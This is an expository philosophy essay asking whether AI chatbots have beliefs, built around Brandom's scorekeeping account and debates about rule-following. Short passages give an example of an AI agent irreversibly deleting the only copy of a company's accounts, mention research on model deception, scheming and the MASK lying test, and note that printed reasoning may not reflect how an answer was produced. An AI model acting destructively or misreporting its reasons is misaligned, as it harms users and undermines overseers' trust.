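# Whether an AI system must belong to a community of reason-givers to have beliefs and desires

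## The question and the terms it needs

People often describe language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as believing and wanting things. Some philosophers think such descriptions can be true only of something that takes part in a certain social practice. According to the American philosopher Robert Brandom (born 1950), to have a belief is to hold a position in a practice in which people make claims, ask one another for reasons and keep track of what each person is committed to. If he is right, a machine that takes no part in this practice has no beliefs, even if it talks fluently. Many other philosophers think that the right kind of internal state, or the right pattern of behaviour, is enough.

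Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the city museum is open today. The chatbot says it is, and gives as its reason that the museum opens every weekday and today is Monday. The user objects that this Monday is a public holiday and that the museum closes on public holidays. The chatbot withdraws its claim and suggests calling ahead. Later the user tells a friend, "It believed the museum was open."

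That sentence might be true because something inside the machine represented the museum as open and steered what it wrote. Or it might be enough that the chatbot's behaviour makes most sense if we assume it had the belief. On Brandom's view, neither is enough unless the chatbot also made a claim it was answerable for, so that the user was entitled to ask for a reason and the chatbot was obliged to give one or withdraw the claim.

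### What the chatbot is

The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that developers train to continue text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the training into two stages. In pretraining, the network receives text and code, often trillions of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors. The resulting system continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, developers train it further on selected examples of prompts and responses, and then on people's rankings of rival responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The most advanced models also learn to write out a "reasoning trace" before they answer. To teach this, developers rely heavily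 on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. The training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

In a conversation, the model takes in the text so far, produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers also connect models to tools, databases and memory, and call the resulting systems "agents". An agent can search the web, run programs and work through a long task without a person prompting every step. A chatbot's answer about the museum may therefore come from its training text or from the museum's web page, which it has just looked up. The reason it prints for its answer is also weaker evidence than it seems. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the logical validity of a reasoning trace can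 have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

How a chatbot was trained doesn't settle whether it believes anything. Answering that requires a view of what beliefs are. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a chatbot believes nothing because it was trained to predict tokens and so does nothing else. They are right to resist this argument. It leaves out later training, which optimises the network for other functions, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped animals for reproductive success, but it doesn't follow that a heron looking for fish is only reproducing.

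### Content, and whose content it is

Philosophers call beliefs and desires intentional states, meaning mental states that are about something. "Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". What someone believes or desires is the propositional content of the state, which English expresses with a that-clause, such as "that the museum is open". If one person believes that the museum is open and another wants it to be open, their states have the same content.

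Content comes with a standard of correctness. The belief that a museum is open is mistaken if the doors are locked, and a state that could never be mistaken would not be a belief about the museum. It is hard to explain where this standard comes from. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog in which flies, and occasionally bees, cause a certain neural state. If the state's content is whatever causes it, then the state means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. One common solution appeals to function. Evolution or a learning process selected the state because it helped detect flies, so the state is in error when a bee causes it. Brandom appeals instead to the standards to which speakers hold one another. A claim is wrong by those standards, which also determine what the claim means.

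Intentionality can be derived or original. The sign on the museum's door is about the museum only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Original intentionality is content that a thing has in its own right, and the usual example is the belief of the person who reads the sign. It seems fairly easy for a language model to get derived content. Lederman and Mahowald, whose view is among those Millière and Buckner survey, propose that a model's sentences inherit their meaning causally from the human writing in its training data. Borg also grants the sentences a meaning, which they get by deference to the linguistic community, but denies that the model has original intentionality. On a view like hers, the words on the screen mean that the museum is open, but whether the chatbot believed it is a separate question.

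That question is also separate from whether the system is conscious. Sentience is the capacity for awareness or feeling, while sapience is the capacity to use concepts and reasons. Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, interviewed Brandom about the difference, and he set a clear boundary for sapience. He allowed that some primates follow norms and treat one another as having acted properly or improperly, but he thinks they lack a practice that separates commitment (what someone is bound to stand by) from entitlement (whether she has adequate reason or authority for it). He saw no reason in principle why a computer could not use concepts, and he rejected the argument, which he credits to the philosopher John Searle, that artificial intelligence without sentience makes no sense. So someone who follows Brandom cannot dismiss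 the user's remark on the ground that the chatbot feels nothing.

### Sellars's space of reasons

Brandom took the idea that mental life is connected to justification from another American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989). In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars asks what makes a remark like "This is green" an expression of knowledge. He first considers whether it is enough that the speaker reliably tends to say "This is green" when looking at green things in standard conditions. Such a remark has some authority, because a listener can infer from it that something green is there, and a linguistic community may reasonably encourage people to talk that way. But a thermometer has authority in the same sense, even though it knows nothing about the temperature.

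Sellars thinks the speaker must also recognise the authority of her own report. She has to know that remarks like hers, in conditions like these, are reliable signs of green things. So nobody can know just one thing by looking, since knowing that this is green requires knowing a good deal else. Sellars concludes that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says". We are not describing the state in the way we describe someone when we report her temperature.

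The requirement that every observation rest on earlier knowledge about which remarks are reliable threatens a regress, since that knowledge came from earlier observations. Sellars answers that a speaker making an observation must be able to cite past cases as evidence of reliability, but she need not have known what those cases were when they happened. A long period of mere verbal habit can come first, and nothing in that period has to count as knowledge. Sellars was writing about people, but if his reply is sound, starting with only verbal habits does not by itself disqualify a speaker, and a language model acquires habits of roughly that sort in pretraining.

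Brandom extends the idea in Sellars's famous sentence from knowing to believing and meaning. On his view, to take someone to believe that the museum is open is to treat her as bound to stand by that claim and as open to being asked what entitles her to it. He also makes the space of reasons social, since speakers ask one another for reasons and keep track of which reasons each of them owes.

The first of these extensions needs its own argument. Someone can agree that knowledge requires reasons and still regard belief as an ordinary psychological state that people, dogs and perhaps machines can have without being able to defend what they believe. If the discussion of "This is green" succeeds, it shows that a thermometer-like speaker has no knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether such a speaker has beliefs.

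### Three theses that are easy to confuse

Brandom calls a practice of making claims, asking for reasons and giving them a discursive practice. A member, in the sense that matters here, is a participant who holds others to their commitments and whom others hold to its own. The claim that belief depends on such a practice can mean at least three different things:

- The attributor thesis: whoever attributes a belief must belong to a community of reason-givers.
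- The content thesis: the content that the attributor ascribes, such as "that the museum is open", must come from such a community.
- The community requirement: the system that gets the credit for the belief must itself be a member, because only members have beliefs and desires in the full sense.

Now suppose that the chatbot in the museum case would drop its claim in response to any remark. It drops the claim when the user mentions the public holiday, but it would do so just as quickly if he said that his cousin dislikes museums. Two messages later it recommends an afternoon visit, as if the user had never mentioned the holiday. It never asks him how he knows about the closing days, and it would accept the opposite from him just as readily.

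The user's remark that this chatbot "believed the museum was open" satisfies the attributor thesis, since he is a competent speaker who gives and asks for reasons. It also satisfies the content thesis, because "the museum is open" gets its content from how English speakers use it. They take it as a reason to set out for the museum, and they don't let anyone assert it together with "the museum is shut all day". But the chatbot isn't a member of the community of reason-givers. It doesn't hold anyone to anything, and no objection binds it for longer than a message or two. According to the community requirement, the user's remark is therefore false, or true only in some reduced sense. The other two theses don't imply this, because they concern the person who attributes the belief and the language he uses. Someone could accept both and still credit the chatbot with a belief, just as a dog's owner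 can say in English, to other English speakers, that the dog believes the ball is under the sofa.

The exchange as first told does not show whether the chatbot was like this. A chatbot that backed down because a place closed for a holiday cannot also be open would have produced the same words. To tell the two apart, someone would have to vary the objection and see how the chatbot responds later in the conversation.

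The theses are easy to confuse because an argument for one can look like an argument for another. Even if contents come from communities, the community requirement follows only with a further premise, such as that a system has a belief with a certain content only if it can answer for that content itself. The case for the requirement depends mainly on whether such a premise can be defended.

In the interview with Frápolli and Wischin, Brandom distinguished two related questions. The first is whether a computer could take part in human discursive practices, using expressions that people have already made meaningful. The second, which he thought much harder, is whether a group of computers could give meaning to their own messages without any dealings with people. He did not rule out either possibility. The question about the museum chatbot is of the first kind, since its words had their meaning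 before it existed.

In the same answer, Brandom said computers were already "second-class members" of the discursive community. This concedes little, because his example was that people use machines to extend their senses and treat them as reporters of what is going on. A thermometer can do that much, and Sellars argued that this is not enough. Brandom gave the interview in July 2018, about two years before GPT-3, the first language model to become widely known, so he was not judging systems that give reasons and retract claims.

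### True attributions and useful ones

A driver whose satnav tells her to turn around may say that it thinks she is on the side road. This explains the instruction and predicts that the instruction will stop once the satnav locates the car more accurately. Few people would conclude that the satnav has beliefs in the sense that the driver does. So attributing a belief to something can help people predict what it will do, even if not everyone who does so means it literally.

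There is now good evidence that attributing beliefs to language models is useful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that talk of beliefs was of little use for early models, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for it to predict what they do. The study limits its claim to prediction and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. This seems right. For example, the community requirement is a claim about what belief is, so someone who accepts it can use the word "believes" to predict a chatbot's next message as freely as anyone else.

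Philosophers disagree about how wide the gap is between its being useful to credit an AI system with beliefs and its being true that the system has them. Fictionalists, as described in Millière and Buckner's survey, treat a model's beliefs as a convenient pretence that keeps conversation running smoothly. Other philosophers see little or no gap, because they hold that a system has beliefs if crediting it with them is the best explanation of its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever start from the fact that people say, literally and with good reason, that a chatbot answered their question. They argue that answering a question makes no sense without beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that the chatbot answered must accept that it has both. A defender of the community requirement can question whether the chatbot answered the question about the museum or only produced words that would have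 been an answer had a person written them.

The difference matters in practice when we use words like "lie". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* points out that researchers define deception and scheming in terms of what a model believes and intends, and that MASK, a test of lying, elicits a model's beliefs and compares its statements with them. If the chatbot believed that the museum was shut when it wrote that it was open, it may have lied to the user. If it believed that the museum was open, it made a mistake. If it has no beliefs, it did neither. The user may make a wasted trip in all three cases, so a developer who only wants to catch such outputs can work with the useful sense of "believes", but a literal accusation of lying requires that the chatbot actually have the belief.

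## How a scorekeeper attributes a belief

Brandom set out his account at length in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and more briefly in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), where he proposes to explain the meanings of sentences and the contents of beliefs by the part they play in reasoning. Both books compare conversation to a game with no winner, in which every player keeps a score for every other player. The score records what a player is committed to and which of those commitments the player is entitled to.

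Brandom took the word "scorekeeping" from David Lewis, whose paper *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) compared conversation with baseball. Lewis's score belongs to the conversation as a whole. It covers what the speakers take for granted, which things are most prominent and how precisely they are talking, and it tends to shift so that whatever people say counts as acceptable. If someone remarks that the museum's café is open too and nobody objects, everyone then takes it for granted that the museum has a café. Brandom added the thesis that a speaker's beliefs consist in her score, which nothing in Lewis's paper implies. A programmer could write software that keeps a score of Lewis's kind without taking any view about minds.

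### What an assertion does

According to *Making It Explicit*, someone who asserts that the museum is open today commits herself to that claim and to whatever follows from it. She also licenses her listeners to repeat the claim on her authority and takes on a duty to justify it if someone properly challenges her.

The consequences matter because without them there would be no assertion. Brandom argues in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, the last chapter of *Articulating Reasons*, that a list of all the sentences a person is disposed to utter is not yet a list of her beliefs. She could perhaps hold an isolated belief with no consequences (his example is that cows look goofy), but if no sentence on the list ever affected what else belonged there, we would learn nothing further about her from it. A parrot can produce the sounds "The swatch is red", but on Brandom's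 view it asserts nothing, because it has no idea that the swatch must then be coloured and cannot be green. These are consequences that speakers ought to accept. People regularly miss the consequences of what they say and still count as making assertions.

The duty to justify requires a second entry in the score. Asking a speaker for a reason makes sense only if she might not have one, so the players need to record which of her commitments she is entitled to.

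Speakers are entitled to most of their assertions by default. If a colleague mentions that she had eggs for breakfast, nobody needs proof before believing her. Brandom protects this default by treating a challenge as a move that may itself need a reason, so the demand for reasons doesn't have to go on forever. "But today is a public holiday" is a proper challenge, while a child's repeated "Why?" may not be.

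After a proper challenge, the speaker has to regain her entitlement to the claim. She might infer it from other claims to which she is entitled, such as that the museum opens every weekday and that today is Wednesday. She might rely on observation, if she is standing in front of the open doors and her listener considers her a reliable reporter of such things. Or she might refer the challenger to whoever told her, which is how Brandom explains testimony. A user who tells a friend that the museum is open "because the chatbot said so" repeats the claim but passes the duty to justify it to the chatbot, which would then have to give a reason, perhaps by citing the museum's web page.

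A speaker can also lose entitlement to a claim without being challenged, by making another claim that is incompatible with it. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Brandom's scorekeeper therefore assesses entitlement in two stages. She first notes which commitments the speaker appears entitled to, then removes the entitlement to any that are incompatible with the speaker's other commitments.

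In *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons*, Millson objects that these moves are not enough. Players in Brandom's simplest version of the game can only assert and infer, and Millson argues that anyone who cannot ask questions cannot assert either. The objection is plausible because it is hard to see what a demand for a reason could be if it isn't a question. If Millson is right, a system that could answer questions but not ask them would not be making assertions.

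Piwek's *Towards a Computational Account of Inferentialist Meaning* recasts part of this scorekeeping game in a form that a computer could run. Players can assert, challenge or retract a sentence, make an observation, or perform an action. Each has a "commitment store" that lists what the player has asserted, and rules of inference generate the further commitments that follow. Piwek says that he departs from Brandom in places. In particular, he leaves out the difference between endorsing a claim and attributing it to someone else, and that difference makes two people's records of the same speaker diverge.

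### One chatbot, two records

Ana and Ben are reading the same message from a chatbot. It contains two claims: "The museum is open today" and "It closes on Mondays." Both readers take the second claim to cover every Monday without exception. Ana thinks that today is Monday and Ben thinks that it is Tuesday, but neither has mentioned the date to the chatbot. If they treat the chatbot as a player, their records look like this:

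| Claim | How it gets onto the record | Ana's record of the chatbot | Ben's record of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is open today | The chatbot asserted it | Committed, not entitled | Committed and entitled |
| The museum closes on Mondays | The chatbot asserted it | Committed, not entitled | Committed and entitled |
| Today is not Monday | It follows from the two assertions | Committed, not entitled | Committed and entitled |
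| The museum is closed today | It follows if today is Monday | Committed, not entitled | Not on the record |
| The museum is open on at least one Monday | It follows if today is Monday | Committed, not entitled | Not on the record |
| The museum is open on at least one Tuesday | It follows if today is Tuesday | Not on the record | Committed and entitled |

Ana writes down the two assertions. She then adds "The museum is closed today", which follows from them and her own belief that today is Monday. This is incompatible with "The museum is open today", so she withholds entitlement from both. She also has to withhold it from "It closes on Mondays", because otherwise the chatbot would inherit an entitlement to say that the museum is closed today, which she has just denied it.

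In *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, MacFarlane (2009) illustrates the same rule with a scorekeeper called Jill, who stars each claim a speaker is entitled to. When Tom says that boysenberries are red and also that they are blue, Jill keeps both claims on his list but stars neither. The rule doesn't determine which claim Tom should give up.

Ben finds no clash, so he leaves the chatbot's default entitlements in place. If he also accepts that the museum is open, he treats the chatbot as knowing it. Philosophers have often analysed knowledge as justified true belief, and *Making It Explicit* recasts that analysis as three things a scorekeeper does. Ben attributes a commitment (the belief), attributes an entitlement to it (the justification), and undertakes the same commitment himself, which is his way of taking the belief to be true.

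Ana and Ben heard and understood the same words, but their records differ because each works out the consequences using their own other beliefs. A calendar would show who is right about the day, but neither record is the official one. The table shows normative attitudes, meaning what Ana and Ben take the chatbot to be committed and entitled to. Whether the chatbot has these commitments and entitlements, which are normative statuses, is a further question, and filling in a table doesn't make it capable of having them.

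Suppose Ana writes back, "But today is Monday." The chatbot could withdraw the claim that the museum is open today. MacFarlane explains that a withdrawal removes a commitment and its consequences, and can restore entitlements that the commitment was blocking. On Ana's record, "It closes on Mondays" would get its mark back, and "The museum is closed today" would get one too. The chatbot could instead withdraw the claim about Mondays, or insist that today is Tuesday and give a reason. Any of these would be a legitimate move. If it ignored the date and repeated that the museum was open, Ana's record would stay the same, and the chatbot would still owe her a reason.

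### "Believes that" and "believes of"

Ana can report the first row of the table by saying, "The chatbot believes that the museum is open today." She can also say, "The chatbot believes of a Monday that the museum is open on it." The second sentence sounds stiff, but it is true by her own beliefs, and a listener can learn from it what has gone wrong. She would be wrong to say, "The chatbot believes that the museum is open on a Monday." The chatbot would reject this, since it has just said that the museum closes on Mondays.

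Philosophers call the first kind of report *de dicto* ("about what is said") and the second *de re* ("about the thing"). Brandom distinguishes them by who is responsible for the words. The words after "that" should be ones the believer would accept. The words after "of" pick out what the belief is about, and the reporter chooses them based on what she herself takes to be true. Ana is responsible for the words "a Monday". Ben, reporting the same assertion, would say that the chatbot believes of a Tuesday that the museum is open on it.

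People need both forms because they use one another's claims as information. Suppose a museum guard says, "The woman in the grey coat can let you in." A visitor who knows that she is the museum's director can conclude that the director can let him in, even if the guard doesn't know who she is. To learn from the guard, the visitor has to restate the guard's claim in terms that connect with his own beliefs. Brandom thinks we can understand claims as being about things in the world only because we can move between two people's perspectives in this way.

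A carelessly worded report can attribute to a system a belief it never had. Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder that it had described as temporary files, and the folder held the only copy of a company's accounts. It may be true that the agent believed *of* the only copy of the accounts that it was safe to delete. But reporting that the agent believed *that* the only copy of the accounts was safe to delete makes it sound reckless, when it may not have known what was in the folder.

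The table also separates what the chatbot acknowledges from what it is committed to as a consequence. The chatbot acknowledges that the museum is open today, because it wrote that. It never wrote that today is not Monday, but anyone who says the museum is open today and closes on Mondays is bound to accept this. In *Making It Explicit* Brandom observes that people use the word "belief" in both ways. In one sense a person believes only what she is ready to avow, while in the other she also believes what follows from it, even if she has never thought about it or would deny it. He therefore often replaces the word with "doxastic commitment", meaning commitment to the truth of a claim.

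The consequences on Ana's record rest on different premises. "Today is not Monday" follows from the chatbot's two claims alone, so it is fair to hold the chatbot to it in any argument. "The museum is closed today" follows only when Ana adds her own premise about the date. She may have caught the chatbot in a mistake about the date or the museum, but she has not caught it believing a contradiction, because its two claims are consistent on any day but Monday.

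### Entailment by incompatibility

So far the scorekeepers have simply known what follows from what. Brandom uses incompatibility to define one kind of consequence. A claim *p* entails a claim *q* when everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. If I(*p*) stands for the set of all claims incompatible with *p*, the definition reads:

*p* entails *q* if and only if I(*q*) ⊆ I(*p*)

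The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the first set is also a member of the second.

"Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is a mammal" under the definition, because everything incompatible with Rex being a mammal is also incompatible with his being a dog. For example, the claims that he is a trout, a lizard or a bicycle are incompatible with both. "Rex is a mammal" doesn't entail "Rex is a dog", because "Rex is a cat" is incompatible with his being a dog but compatible with his being a mammal.

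The result depends on which other claims the players can make. If the only other claims about Rex in a language were "Rex is a trout" and "Rex is a stone", both would be incompatible with "Rex is a dog" and with "Rex is a mammal". Those last two sentences would then entail each other and have the same meaning. This illustrates why Brandom denies that anyone could grasp a single concept in isolation.

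Incompatibility entailment is the strictest of three kinds of inference that Brandom distinguishes. The second kind, which he regards as a generalisation of deductive reasoning, preserves commitment, so anyone committed to the premises is committed to the conclusion. The weakest kind preserves only entitlement. Someone entitled to say that the museum's web page lists it as open has a good reason to say that it is open, but she could accept what the page lists and suspend judgement about whether the museum is open. Brandom holds that every incompatibility entailment preserves commitment and every commitment-preserving inference preserves entitlement, but that neither relation holds in reverse.

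He also uses incompatibility to answer a worry about the whole approach. If the score consists of social standings, it may seem that players can only talk about one another's standings. Whenever a speaker may properly assert "The swatch is red", she may also properly assert "I am now entitled to claim that the swatch is red". If content were just a matter of when a speaker may assert a sentence, the two would mean the same. But they differ in content because they are incompatible with different claims. "I do not exist" is incompatible with the second but not the first. And if there is no swatch, but something is stimulating the speaker's optic nerve exactly as a red one would, the first sentence is false, though she may still be entitled to assert it.

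The reply refutes the charge that the account turns every claim into a claim about speakers. But it assumes the players already treat the right claims as incompatible, and it doesn't explain what would make a whole community wrong about which claims are incompatible.

### Inferences that an added premise defeats

Much everyday reasoning is looser than the inference from dogs to mammals. If today is a weekday, it is reasonable to conclude that the museum is open. That conclusion no longer follows if we add that today is a public holiday. It follows again if we add that the museum is opening specially for an exhibition, and fails again if we add that a burst pipe has flooded the entrance hall. An inference is defeasible if adding premises can defeat it in this way, even when all the original premises still stand. Brandom's example in *Articulating Reasons* is the inference that a dry, well-made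 match will light when someone strikes it, which fails if there is no oxygen in the room.

Ordinary deductive logic does not allow this, because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. The inference about the museum is not an entailment by incompatibility either, because "A flood has closed the museum for the week" is incompatible with the museum's being open today but not with today's being a weekday. Nobody could repair the inference by listing every exception among the premises, because no one could finish the list. Speakers don't need the list, because they can recognise a defeater, such as a burst pipe, when somebody mentions it.

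Observation is open to defeat too. Piwek gives the example of someone who sees that John has all the symptoms of measles, including what looks like a rash, and concludes that he has the disease. The conclusion would be wrong if the spots had been drawn with a red marker pen. Piwek therefore makes defeasible inference central to his version of the game, where it connects what a player perceives with what the player may assert.

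In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), Ulf Hlobil and Brandom treat implication as a relation between a set of premises and a conclusion. They start from defeasible implications, which can fail when premises are added, and treat monotonic ones, which cannot, as a special case. "Today is a weekday" can imply that the museum is open, but not when "Today is a public holiday" is added. Hlobil and Brandom call the range of additional premises that an implication would survive its "range of subjunctive robustness", and they use such ranges to say what a sentence means. The inference about the museum would survive learning that it is raining, but not that the museum has flooded. Someone who understands the inference knows at least roughly which additional premises would defeat it.

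They also restate implication in terms of the score. A set of premises implies a conclusion when a speaker committed to accepting all the premises cannot be entitled to reject the conclusion. Logical words such as "if" let speakers state the implications they had been relying on. A set of premises implies "If today is a weekday, the museum is open" exactly when adding "Today is a weekday" to the set would imply that the museum is open. So the conditional can be correct in one conversation but fail in another where someone has mentioned that today is a holiday.

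Defeasible inferences make the scorekeeper's job harder. If all inferences were monotonic, she could add each new commitment with its consequences and leave the earlier ones alone until she found a clash. With defeasible inferences, a new claim can remove the support for an old one without contradicting it, so to keep score properly she has to go back and check the earlier commitments. For example, "Today is a public holiday" doesn't contradict "The museum is open today", since some museums do open on holidays, but it removes the reason the chatbot gave for saying the museum is open.

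### What a belief is on this account

For Brandom, believing that the museum is shut means being committed to the claim that it is. The belief gets its content from what else it commits the believer to, what would entitle her to it, and what it rules out. Its consequences include actions as well as further claims, since someone who believes that the museum is shut and wants to see the paintings has a reason to stay at home.

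Brandom (2016), in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, traces this view to Immanuel Kant. Descartes had distinguished minds from bodies by the special way we know our own thoughts. On Brandom's reading, Kant held that judging differs from what other creatures do because the person who judges is responsible for the judgement, not because judging involves a special kind of mental process. Others can therefore assess the judgement by the rules for its concepts. If this is right, a complete map of a network's internal states would not by itself show that the network believes anything, nor would the absence of a familiar inner process show that it has no beliefs.

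The account therefore depends heavily on the notion of commitment, which not everyone finds clear enough. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison cannot be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. Ana's record shows one difference between the two pairs. In standard logics of obligation, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but Ana counts the chatbot as committed to five claims without being entitled to any of them. Brandom can reply that he meant the comparison only as a guide, but then he needs another explanation of what it is to be bound by a claim.

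MacFarlane raises a different problem. The rules of the game specify how a scorekeeper should update her records, but not what a speaker should infer. A speaker committed to a claim might do better to drop it than to accept something that follows from it. Hlobil and Brandom's restatement partly meets this point, since it rules out accepting the premises while rejecting the conclusion but allows the speaker to give up a premise.

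It doesn't answer the other half of MacFarlane's objection, which is that the score leaves out a speaker's grounds. Suppose Tom says an apple is ripe and someone challenges him. He answers, "It's a Winesap and it's red." A scorekeeper who considers this a good reason will restore his entitlement, even if Tom never drew the inference and doesn't think the colour has anything to do with ripeness. Ordinarily we would want to know whether he believed the apple was ripe *because* it was red. The same problem arises with a chatbot whose printed reasons may have played no part in producing its answer. As Brandom describes the score, giving a good reason when challenged is enough for entitlement, whatever actually led the chatbot to say that the museum was open.

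## Why content is said to depend on a community

Ana and Ben disagree about what the chatbot is entitled to say, but both take it for granted that "open" rules out "closed". Brandom's main argument that belief is social concerns what they take for granted. He holds that words and thoughts have content only because people assess how others use them. The argument starts from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), whose *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) asks what it is to follow a rule. Its steps are roughly these:

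1. A word or thought has content only if there is a difference between using it correctly and using it incorrectly.
2. Explicit rules can't supply this difference, because people have to apply a rule, and they can apply it correctly or incorrectly.
3. Regular behaviour can't supply it either, because any finite run of behaviour fits many different regularities.
4. So the difference must come from someone's treating uses as correct or incorrect in practice.
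5. Nobody can do this for herself alone, so the assessment must come from others.
6. So there is content only where there is a community whose members assess one another.

If "correct" just means "true", it is hard to deny that content requires a difference between correct and incorrect use. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, understands the requirement in this minimal way and thinks no philosopher can seriously reject it. But "correct" can also mean "what someone ought to do", and Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, notes that a number of philosophers deny that meaning is normative in any such sense. "The museum is open" can be false without anyone having broken an obligation. MacFarlane raises the similar possibility that, even if people ought to assert only truths, truth is a descriptive notion to which they have attached a norm. The ambiguity matters because it is much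 easier to see why obligations would need a community than why truth would.

### Rules need applying

Suppose a teacher explains the word "green" with the rule "Call a thing green if it is green." Hattiangadi (2003) points out in *Making it Implicit* that a pupil could take this to mean calling green things green until tomorrow and blue things green after that, a colour concept like Nelson Goodman's "grue". The teacher could add a second rule about how to read the first, but the pupil could misread that one too. If understanding a word always required understanding a rule, understanding that rule would require another, and so on without end, so nobody could understand any word.

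Wittgenstein concluded that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". Brandom takes this to mean that explicit rules rest on norms implicit in what people do. Salis explains that knowledge of these norms is a kind of know-how. Someone knows how to ride a bicycle, apply a concept or draw an inference if she can tell good performances from bad ones in practice, which she can do long before she can state any rule.

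Explicit rules can be useful despite the regress. A sign listing a museum's opening hours guides visitors, but only because they already know how to read it.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives the best-known argument against the view that what people regularly do determines which rule they are following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the book as the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules.

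Imagine a woman who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 57 + 68, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "+" as she used it before, she should answer 5. He claims that by "+" she had always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

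| Problem | Has she done it before? | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 20 + 30 | Yes | 50 | 50 |
| 56 + 56 | Yes | 112 | 112 |
| 57 + 68 | No | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic knows that 57 plus 68 is 125, but he wants to know which fact about the woman made it true that she meant plus. Her past answers fit both functions. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but he can reply that by "count" she meant an operation that agrees with counting unless either heap has 57 or more things, in which case the result is 5. She might recall feeling guided by a rule, but she could have had the same feeling while following the other rule or no rule.

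She could also say that she was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. Kripke has two objections. Her dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too large for her to add. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit and we use her answers to define what she means, we have to conclude that she is correctly computing some odd function, when in fact she is adding badly. Brandom relies on the second objection, since there is no difference between right and wrong if whatever someone is disposed to do counts as right.

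Blackburn thinks this underrates dispositions. A glass is brittle even though it will never be in most of the places where it could break, and the woman may likewise have a disposition that covers sums she will never live to finish. She is disposed to use a certain procedure, and we can ask what answer she would accept if she repeated it often enough. She is also disposed to replace some of her answers, which distinguishes her mistakes from her considered results. People who follow a "bent" rule such as quus usually show it early. Blackburn imagines a bricklayer told to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If he takes this to mean "two at a time up to a thousand, then four", he may well object at once, because he can't carry four.

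Even so, Blackburn agrees with Kripke that dispositions don't explain what it is to be *faithful* to a rule. At most they give us standards for deciding which function someone means. He compares two calculators with identical circuits. Engineers designed one to add, but a hardware error makes it compute a bent function. They designed the other to compute that bent function. Only the first makes mistakes, and its circuits don't explain why, because the standard it fails to meet comes from what its makers wanted.

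A rich enough set of dispositions may well determine that the woman means plus. It is less clear that it also explains why she *ought* to answer 125, and Brandom's case against regularity depends on its failing to explain this.

### Does correctness need an assessor?

For Brandom, the missing "ought" comes from assessment. *Games and Workshops* (2010) objects that he has taken the wrong model for language, and argues that words are more like hammers than like chess pieces. In chess, a bishop may move only diagonally because players accept diagonal moves and reject others. Nothing else makes the rule correct, so the players can't all be wrong about it. Carpenters also have accepted ways of using tools, but carpentry has a purpose beyond following them. A carpenter who builds better houses by using a hammer in a new way is using it well, even if every other carpenter disapproves.

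If *Games and Workshops* is right, a use of language can be good or bad because of what the speaker is trying to do, whatever her peers think. A defender of Brandom can reply that trying to build a house is already an intentional state, because the carpenter wants the house to stand up and that desire has content. Her goals can therefore explain why some uses of a hammer are mistakes, but not where content comes from. *Games and Workshops* accepts this consequence and holds that acting for a purpose comes before language. The disagreement is therefore about whether a creature without language can have purposes with content of their own. Anyone who explains error by biological function, as in the case of the frog that snaps at a bee, will say that it can.

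### Assessing oneself

Even if correctness requires assessment, it doesn't follow that somebody else must do the assessing, since people often check their own work.

The usual argument for requiring a community is that a person on her own cannot tell being right from seeming right. In Wittgenstein's example, a person keeps a diary and writes down a sign whenever she has a certain sensation. She has only her own impression that today's sensation is the same as last week's, so "whatever is going to seem right is right". Other people would give her something to check her use against. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes a reading of Wittgenstein on which we judge that a speaker means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours.

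Blackburn replies that a community has the same problem. Its members have done only finitely many sums between them, and their agreement so far fits plus and many bent alternatives. If the sceptic's point works against the woman, it also works against everyone she knows. If the community answers that its members simply *regard* one another as meaning plus, the woman can regard herself in the same way. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life, and asks why agreement among people should be good enough if agreement between last week's self and today's is not.

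Agreement with others doesn't make an answer in arithmetic right. If the woman's whole community suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 = 5, she would still be right to say 125. In an orchestra, agreement is itself the standard, so a violinist who plays C sharp while everyone else plays a C major chord is wrong because the others are playing something else.

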